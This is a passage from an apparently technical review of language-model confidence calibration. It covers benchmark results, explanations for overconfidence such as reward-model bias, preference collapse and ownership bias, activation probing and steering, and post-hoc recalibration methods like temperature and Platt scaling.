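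Rounding explains little of this. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five changes a number by at most 2.5 points, far too little to produce an ECE of 0.150. Claude Sonnet 4 gave multiples of five 98.8% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.063, lower than that of any of the chat models.

Some reasoning models may have known the life tables. Michael and colleagues had a language model check all the written reasoning for specific values from the tables, and it flagged strong evidence in 71.5% of replies from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.7% from the chat model DeepSeek-V3. Recalling the tables is a legitimate way to know the odds, but it will not help with other kinds of question. Recall also cannot fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.040, with strong evidence in only one reply. When the researchers kept only the replies without any sign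 of the tables, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, although three of the reasoning models had fewer than fifty such replies each.

The advantage did not hold on every other set. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most overconfident of the eleven models on HaluEval, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was overconfident by 39 points on the logic puzzles. Both solved fewer than half of the puzzles, while the other three reasoning models solved nearly all of them.

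### Confidence Bench and the near-ceiling answers of small models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers models released up to early 2026. Its 200 multiple-choice questions were written for it and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Fifty questions require imagining a physical scene, fifty require precise arithmetic, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The last fifty ask for facts that can't be known without special access, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

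The table shows seven of the models and a human volunteer. The last column gives the Brier score each would have had by stating its average accuracy, $a$, as the confidence for every answer, which is $a(1-a)$.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
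| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. The comparison mixes knowledge with calibration, however, and the constant forecast separates them better. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the random guesser, but its varying confidence still improved on a constant one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 it brought no improvement, and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it did great harm. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score,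 but Gemini relied more on its higher accuracy and Claude gained more from its confidences.

The human score comes from one person, who had a minute per question and could search the internet, so it cannot show how people in general compare with the models. Some rankings are also harder to interpret because of how the benchmark handles refusals. It replaces an unusable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence, which carries an average penalty of 0.1875, whereas a confident mistake can carry a penalty of nearly 1. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, which probably improved its Brier score of 0.133. Most of the refusals were on the word questions, often because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

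GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, a difference from standard effort that is within the variation between runs.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, almost always stated either about 25% or something between 80% and 100%, and the high numbers had little relation to whether its answers were right. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly in the study by Michael and colleagues. On the four sets with fixed answer options, its mean confidence stayed between 86% and 95% while its accuracy ranged from 34% to 91%. Zhang and colleagues saw the same bunching in small base models, which mostly stated a confidence of 8 or 10 out of 10. A model whose confidence is always near the maximum looks well calibrated on an easy test but very poorly calibrated on a hard one.

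### How much of the overconfidence is difficulty

In these results, overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence when they are easy, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. If confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as difficulty varies, which would produce the effect even without a general tendency towards overconfidence.

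Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each question in half of a test and a 50% chance on each question in the other half, but cannot distinguish the easy questions from the hard ones. It states 70% confidence every time. Over the whole test it is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 20 points on the hard half and underconfident by 20 points on the easy half. On a benchmark made only of the hard questions, it would appear badly overconfident.

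More generally, let $p$ be the true chance of being right on a question and $\mu$ its average over the test. If stated confidence is

$$c = \mu + b(p - \mu) + \text{noise}$$

with $b$ between 0 and 1 and noise that averages zero, then the mean overconfidence on questions with chance $p$ is

$$(1-b)(\mu - p).$$

The gap between confidence and accuracy is positive on questions with below-average accuracy and negative on those with above-average accuracy, so it cancels out over the whole test. Noise of this kind would therefore produce a hard-easy effect but no overall overconfidence.

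The true probabilities in LifeEval are known, so it can be used to test this prediction. The prediction holds for reasoning models, which have a mild hard-easy effect and a mean confidence within 1 point of the truth. It fails for chat models, whose mean confidence is 14 points too high. The noise account could still fit chat models if their confidence is centered on some value other than the test's average success rate. Given the slope in the table, that value would be about 72%, while the actual average was 53%. A center that high is plausible if the models' confidence reflects easier questions they met in training, but then the explanation is noise plus a starting point that is too high.

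LifeEval also gives reason to doubt that the hard-easy effect is only a statistical by-product. Its prompt gives the margin, whereas the model in the example with the two halves could not see which questions were hard. A model that made full use of the prompt would show no hard-easy effect, so stating 34% for a one-year margin is a real error of judgement.

The unknowable questions in Confidence Bench also suggest that difficulty alone doesn't make models overconfident. They are the hardest of the four kinds (the human volunteer got 28% right), yet even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models tended to state 25% and were right more often than that. The questions are plainly unanswerable, and the prompt had told the models that 25 means guessing among the four options. Models seem to be overconfident only when they fail to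 detect the difficulty, as when they make a mistake in a logic puzzle without noticing.

Difficulty also can't explain why two models with the same accuracy on the same questions have such different calibration errors, as the second and third models on Humanity's Last Exam do. Lower on the leaderboard, two models both had about 20% accuracy, but one had a calibration error of 34 and the other 72.

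Even so, a single figure for a model's overconfidence means little unless we know which questions were asked. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in Confidence Bench, but on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 34% of the answers right, Scale Labs measured a calibration error of 46. The 9 points of overconfidence in the study by Michael and colleagues would have been about 25 with only logic puzzles, and negative with only science trivia and reading comprehension. Easy questions also limit how much overconfidence a test can find, because a model that is right 96% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4 points.

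### Stated confidence against token probabilities

In 2023 Tian and colleagues reported that the confidence levels stated by models trained with human feedback were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. Kim and Kang summarize later comparisons that disagreed. One study from 2024 found that token probabilities worked better than stated confidence on less common questions, and another found that agreement among repeated samples worked better than stated confidence.

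Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and both Llama models. The calibration errors were close, with stated confidence slightly better calibrated in most cases, and token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated numbers. But the models had reasoned in writing before answering, which inflates token probabilities and so biases the comparison in favor of stated confidence.

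Without written reasoning, the result reverses, and the token score is better calibrated. In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, compared with about 0.3 for the token score under either prompt used to compute it. For ranking, the better signal depended on the prompt. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while the token score had 0.568 when computed after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt changed which signal was better in 8 cases for ECE and 8 for AUROC.

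The gap in calibration error between stated confidence and token probability also varies by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two measures on AfriMMLU, a version of the MMLU knowledge test in African languages. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probability had an ECE of 0.429, while in English the two ECEs were about equal. The two prompts led to the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions, but stated confidence still had the higher error on those questions. The difference was small on a second test, AfriXNLI.

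A calibration comparison cannot show whether the two measures agree about individual answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this agreement in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on eight classification tasks and two free-text tasks. On the classification tasks, the average correlation between the stated score and the probability of the chosen option was 0.135 across individual questions. When they first averaged each measure for every combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. That higher figure is partly due to post-trained models scoring higher than base models on both measures. Among post-trained models alone, the correlation between the averages was almost exactly zero.

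The correlation is weak partly because both measures vary little. Post-trained models often put nearly all the probability on one option and also state a score near the top of the scale, which limits how strongly the two can correlate. Zhang and colleagues found that a wider spread of stated scores went with a higher correlation, but also with a larger distance between the two measures. A model can therefore rank its answers more usefully without stating better probabilities. Post-trained models' stated scores were also worse calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models.

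They also report that the two measures agree more on easier tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. The 95% interval for the relationship runs from −0.84 to 1.56 across all eight tasks. It excludes zero only after they remove one task, which involves humorous misspellings of names.

Researchers can also combine stated confidence with token probabilities, because the model assigns a probability to each digit of a stated "95". Merdjanovska and colleagues use these digit probabilities to turn the stated confidence into a continuous value. If a model gave 70% to a first digit of 9 and 30% to an 8, with 5 as the second digit in both cases, the result would be 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 85, or 92. For the open model Qwen3-32B, these values had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the stated numbers across four datasets, so they mostly keep the original order. They also separate answers that had received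 the same round number. The method works only where token probabilities are available.

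## Where the overconfidence comes from

Several things could raise a chatbot's stated confidence. The text it learns from may be full of confident statements, later training may reward such statements, and the layout of a conversation can raise the confidence it reports when a user asks how sure it is. All three explanations could be true, but some have much better evidence than others.

### Imitation of how people express certainty

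A base model completing the line "Confidence:" writes a number that would be likely to follow it in its training text. If people mostly write down a percentage when they feel sure, the model will produce high numbers whatever the question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues credit Xiong and colleagues (2024) with the idea that models imitate how people express uncertainty. Consistent with this idea, Zhang and colleagues observed that their small base models mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or 10 out of 10 before any training on human preferences.

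Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched training data for the source of models' stated confidence. They worked mainly with the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data. Each model answered a question and then stated the probability that its answer was correct. For each reply, the researchers retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the stated probability.

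They estimated each document's influence from gradients, which show how training on a text would change the model's weights (here, those of its input layer). A document counts as influential if it would change the weights in much the same direction as the confidence statement would:

$$\psi(d) = \cos\bigl(\nabla \ell(d),\; \nabla \ell(q, a, p, c)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $d$ the document, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $p$ the request for a confidence and $c$ the stated number.

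Xia and colleagues then compared every document about the question with every document about confidence. The documents about the question had more influence in about 44% of the comparisons for OLMo2-13B, 59% for OLMo2-7B and 54% for OLMo-7B. The documents about confidence therefore had more influence only in the largest model, and none of the three was far from an even split. Later training stages rarely reversed the balance, which suggests that pre-training mostly determines it.

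This is weak evidence for imitation. The search finds only documents with matching words, and Xia and colleagues did not retrain a model without the influential documents to see whether its confidence changed. The results also barely changed when they left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They take this to mean the method is robust, but a measure that hardly depends on the stated confidence can't explain why that confidence is high.

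### Reward models that prefer high numbers

After learning from example responses, many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred reply $y_c$ a higher score $R$ than the rejected reply $y_r$. The loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

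An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident replies, the language model will learn to write them.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took pairs of better and worse replies from the RewardBench benchmark and added a random confidence score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same reply differed only in confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if the reply was bad. When the good reply had a low score and the bad reply had a high score, the models rewarded the bad reply more highly much more often than they did without scores. Preference data rarely contain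 confidence scores, so reward models have had little chance to learn when a high score is justified.

A similar bias affects confidence expressed in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements expressing certainty, and −1.86 to statements expressing doubt. The human raters who produced the preference data were also biased against doubt, but they did not favor emphatic certainty. A model trained on such preferences would learn to avoid hedging more than to insist that it is right.

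It is less clear whether the bias worsens the calibration of stated confidence. Leng and colleagues found that two models gave more confidence scores near the top of the scale after preference training than before on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. But when they trained Llama 3 8B themselves with ordinary PPO, its ECE fell in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and prompt.

Higher accuracy explains much of this. On the GSM8K mathematics problems with written reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and the ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was too confident in every bin, its mean confidence was the sum of accuracy and ECE, or 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. Confidence was already so close to 100% that it could rise only slightly, so the gain in accuracy had a much larger effect on the ECE.

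The training prompts in the ordinary PPO run also did not ask for confidence scores, so the bias had little chance to affect them. In another run, Leng and colleagues kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows the ECE of Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning.

| Dataset | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with requests for confidence |
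|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 |

With the requests, the ECE was higher after PPO than before it on every dataset except object counting. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six, so the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence that a biased reward model can inflate stated confidence, but it comes mainly from one model. Results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA were mixed. Leng and colleagues also designed two versions of PPO that correct the bias.

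### Preference training that concentrates probability

Preference training can also make a model too sure by concentrating its probability on one reply. This is easiest to see in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It treats the language model $\pi$ as its own reward model, with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

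where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the new model to the old one. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$. The expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_w - r_l) = p$, which gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 70% of people prefer the first of two replies, the old model was equally likely to write either, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new model will be about 4,800 times as likely to write the first as the second. It will almost never write the second, even though 30% of people preferred it. Its probabilities would match people's preferences only if $\beta$ were 1. Leng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their DPO runs, which makes the effect far stronger.

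Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The preference-trained models they studied had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20, and further training on subject-specific questions reduced them. Similarly, of the three versions of Mistral 7B that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, the one trained on preferences was the worst calibrated.

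The formula applies to pairs of whole replies and doesn't by itself show that a model will become overconfident in a multiple-choice letter. Xiao and colleagues also measured token probabilities, which are only loosely related to stated confidence. But a stated "95" consists of tokens too, so the same concentration of probability could make a model write its most likely number almost every time. That would explain why stated confidences cluster. A reward model that gives higher scores to high numbers could explain why they cluster near the top of the scale, though this combined explanation is a conjecture.

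### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Another explanation starts from how developers and benchmarks score answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that training favors giving an answer, even a wrong one, over admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and nothing from abstaining, so it should guess even at 1%. If a wrong answer cost $k$ points, guessing would pay only when

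$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With a penalty of three points, for example, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

This explains why models guess, but not why they call a guess 90% certain. Ordinary grading gives "Lyon, 10% sure" the same point as "Lyon, 90% sure", so it doesn't push the stated number up or down. On the unknowable questions in Confidence Bench, models had to pick an option and still tended to state only 25%. Grading probably matters more for the habit of answering without any hedge, which the bias against expressions of doubt would reinforce. Grading also leaves errors in the stated number uncorrected, because a model loses no points for always stating 95%.

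### Answers in the model's own turn

The layout of a conversation can raise stated confidence without any change to the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had their six post-trained models rate each answer option separately, using two versions of the prompt. One version put the option in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and the other put both the question and the option in the user's message.

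The models were more confident in answers from their own turn by an average of 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with stated percentages and 0.268 with phrases. The increase was significant for all 18 combinations of model and method, and ranged from 0.015 for percentages from Llama 3.1 70B to 0.461 for phrases from Qwen3 30B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect.

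They explain the effect by saying that a model trusts how it generates answers, since it would have given a different answer if it had been unsure. But the researchers supplied the answers, including wrong options the model might never have chosen, so the answer's position in the conversation was enough to produce the effect. The wording may also have contributed, because models stating their confidence as percentages or phrases were asked to rate "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

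A simple way to try to correct this bias is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how confident it is. The table gives averages over the six models on MMLU and includes their base versions for comparison.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, answer in the model's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| ECE, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |
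| ECE, base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Brier score, answer in the model's turn | 0.297 | 0.547 | 0.433 |
| Brier score, answer in the user's turn | 0.208 | 0.352 | 0.181 |
| Brier score, base model | 0.163 | 0.342 | 0.288 |

The remedy closed about half of the gap in ECE between the post-trained and base models for P(True), and about five-sixths for percentages. For phrases, it brought the post-trained models' ECE below that of the base models. Much of the large gain for phrases came from the two Qwen models, whose ECEs fell from about 0.55 to 0.13. The ECE of Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 0.451 to 0.426.

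The corrected confidences were still poor. After the remedy, only the phrases had a better Brier score than the 0.1875 a model would get by always stating 25%, and only slightly. The confidences for a question's four options still added up to between 135% and 243% on average.

The effect also appears outside multiple choice. On GSM8K, placing the answer in the model's own turn raised average confidence by 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the method. The increase was 0.08 to 0.11 on TruthfulQA and 0.08 to 0.20 on MMLU questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, confidence rose by 0.076 when measured with P(True), 0.112 with percentages and 0.222 with phrases. Ownership bias could therefore also affect the confidence a model reports in a debate, where its own earlier speeches are in its context.

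### Reading a model's internal signals

These explanations leave open whether an overconfident model lacks the information to state its confidence more accurately, or has that information and fails to use it. Researchers can investigate this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand activations.

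A linear probe predicts some property, such as whether the model will answer correctly, from a weighted sum of these activations. If $h$ is the list of activations, the prediction is $w \cdot h + b$. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to questions whose outcomes they know. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction rises as $h$ moves along it.

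A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Activation steering tests whether a direction affects behavior. While the model is writing, the researchers add a vector $v$ to its activations, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the output changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect on it.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Their questions came from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA (trivia) and TruthfulQA. They measured accuracy by having each model answer every question 50 times, and separately asked the model how confident it was that it could answer correctly.

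In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost always nearly perpendicular, so the low similarity shows only that the probes have no special relation. The two signals could still overlap along other directions. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, which left 96% to 99% of the original fit for stated confidence. Removing the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence left 72% to 96% of the fit for accuracy. The model's stated confidence seems to draw on mostly different information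 from what predicts its accuracy.

The wording of the request changed this relation. Miao and Ungar also computed a direction for each signal by subtracting the average activations in low cases from those in high cases. When the prompt asked only for a confidence, the two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for a confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with high confidence tended to be associated with failure. They call this reasoning contamination, but the name is misleading, because the prompt asked for the confidence before the solution and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the request to solve the problem.

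Steering showed that the confidence direction controls the confidence a model states. For Mistral 7B on MATH, average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% at a steering strength of −0.75 and 99% at 0.75. Vectors computed on MATH also worked on the other datasets, though much more weakly for Qwen. A vector from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the post-trained version's average confidence from 88% to 11%, which suggests that post-training left the mechanism largely intact.

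Miao and Ungar then combined the two methods. For each question, a probe estimated the model's chance of success, and they chose the steering strength that should make the model state that number. On MATH, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The paper's "Brier scores" also fell, to between 0.021 and 0.035, but these can't be compared with Brier scores elsewhere. The paper's scores measure how far the stated confidence is from the model's success rate over 50 attempts at a question, which leaves out the chance involved in any single answer.

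The procedure closes the gap by using a separate probe, trained with the answer key to predict how often the model succeeds on such questions. Steering then makes the model state the probe's estimate. An application could skip the steering and display that estimate directly. The result shows that the activations contain a good estimate and that the stated number is easy to control, but it doesn't show that the model can use the estimate on its own when it states its confidence.

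### A small set of components behind the high numbers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a model produce inflated confidence scores. They studied the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU and on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly the model favored high scores over low ones before it wrote a score, the researchers subtracted the average logit of six low numbers from that of six high ones.

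They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one. In some cases, this sharply reduced the leaning towards high numbers. For those cases, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the drop. The components were attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

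A small part of the network caused most of the leaning. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of it on PopQA and NQOpen. The most influential components were mainly in the middle and late layers. For Qwen, eight of the top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other datasets. In a check on Qwen2.5 7B, the most influential components were again mostly MLP blocks in the middle and late layers.

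Zhao and colleagues then steered the top ten components away from high confidence. The table shows the result for each model and dataset at the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
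| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

The larger Qwen2.5 7B started with an ECE of 0.647 on PopQA and 0.626 on NQOpen, and steering lowered these to 0.068 and 0.109. These are best-case results, because the best steering strength varies and the researchers chose it using results on the same questions.

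Steering mostly improved the overall level of the stated confidences, rather than how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, Qwen's Brier score after steering was still above 0.25, so its confidences were worse than a constant forecast equal to its accuracy, which can never score above 0.25. For Llama on PopQA, a slightly weaker setting gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The stronger setting thus improved the average but lost some of the information in individual numbers. Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to the stated numbers without changing the model, and it had a lower ECE than their interventions in all four cases they compared.

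Their most informative result comes from a control experiment with Qwen on PopQA. Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the components' leaning towards high confidence by 8.5 on average. Replacing it with a different wrong answer of the same type lowered it by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length lowered it by 8.7. The drop therefore depended little on whether the replacement was correct. In these cases, the components leaned more towards high confidence for the model's own answer than for any of the replacements.

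This fits the ownership experiment, in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer between turns. Zhao and colleagues left the answer in the model's turn and changed its content. Confidence depended on both where the answer appeared and what it said. But Zhao and colleagues' result comes from questions chosen because confidence dropped when the correct answer was inserted. On some other questions, the correct answer raised confidence, and none of the components involved were among the original top ten.

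### How much better the internal information is

A model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the clearest comparison, from a test of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. A score based on the probabilities for the first token of its answer reached 0.701, and probes in different layers reached 0.62 to 0.84. All these measures used the same answers, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Further evidence comes from the probe on 842 questions mentioned earlier, which had about 1.6 times the resolution of recalibrated stated confidence.

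A probe learns from an answer key, so it may only learn to recognize the kinds of question that a model tends to fail, such as those about obscure people. Its success therefore doesn't establish that the model knows when it is likely to be wrong. Miao and Ungar's probe makes its estimate before the model has written an answer, so it cannot judge a particular answer. Showing that the probe detects more than question difficulty would require comparing it with a predictor that sees only the text of the question, or testing it on a subject absent from its training. Even information about difficulty would be useful, because the model could in principle base its stated confidence on it.

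The size of the models is a further limit. The experiments on their internals used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems and often state nearly the same confidence for every question. Some models do far better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions and, after correcting errors in the answer key, found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence. The models made only nine and eight mistakes, so these figures are imprecise, but both are far above Gemma's 0.554. The reasoning models on LifeEval also stated probabilities close to the true ones. In models like these, the stated confidence already reflects much of the available information. Outside researchers can't check how much it leaves out in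 a closed model, because probes and steering require access to the model's activations.

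## Correcting confidence without retraining

People who use a closed model cannot steer its activations, but they can still correct the confidence it states. They can compare that confidence with an answer key on some questions and adjust the model's later numbers accordingly. Or they can change the request, which needs no answer key but often takes extra calls to the model.

### Fitting a map on held-out questions

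A calibration map is a function that converts a model's confidence in an answer into an adjusted confidence. To fit it, a researcher has the model answer questions held out from the final test and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then chooses the function whose output best matches those results and applies it to every new confidence, leaving the model's answers unchanged.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for image and text classifiers, is the simplest map. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

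$$P_T(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two options have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the first option's probability falls to 73%. A temperature below 1 would make the model more confident. The option with the highest logit ranks first at any temperature, so accuracy doesn't change.

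Fitting means finding the temperature with the lowest log loss on the held-out answers, which takes a fraction of a second. Some researchers minimise the ECE instead. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues did so for Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), using two-option questions about the latitude of cities. The best temperature was 3.3, which turns a confidence of 99% into 80%, but the ECE was still 0.09.

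A stated confidence has no logits, so the researcher first converts it to log-odds:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. A stated 95% has log-odds of ln 19, or 2.94. A temperature of 2 halves this to 1.47, which converts back to about 81%. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) warns against skipping the conversion. A program that put 0.95 and 0.05 straight into the softmax would treat them as logits. They differ by only 0.9, so the 95% would become 71% even at a temperature of 1, and complete certainty would become 73%.

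A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, and dividing infinity by any temperature leaves it infinite, so the corrected confidence would still be 100%. A single wrong answer at 100% would also make the log loss infinite at every temperature, so no temperature would fit best. Researchers therefore clip a stated 100% to a number just below it, and a stated 0% to a number just above it. The number they choose affects the corrected confidence. At a temperature of 2, a confidence clipped to 99% becomes 91%, and one clipped to 99.9% becomes 97%.

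Platt scaling adds a shift to the log-odds:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Fitting $a$ and $b$ is an ordinary logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds. When labelled answers are scarce, researchers can split them in half, fit a map on each half and apply each map to the other half. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used this method, called cross-fitting, so that no answer was scored with a map fitted to it. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models the researchers had not trained. It fell by at most 0.007 for three they had trained, which were better calibrated to begin with.

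Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the map. It sorts the held-out answers into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in bin $m$ with the share of right answers there:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in B_m} z_i$$

The researcher has to choose the edges of the bins. Isotonic regression, in the description of *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), learns them from the data. It finds the function $g$ that minimises

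$$\sum_i \bigl(g(c_i) - z_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } g \text{ never decreasing.}$$

The usual algorithm starts with the accuracy at each confidence value, ordered from lowest confidence to highest. Wherever accuracy falls from one value to the next, the algorithm merges the two and averages their accuracies, repeating this until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Suppose answers given at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence are right 60%, 72% and 68% of the time, with equally many answers at each value. Accuracy falls between 90% and 95%, so the algorithm changes both confidence values to 70%.

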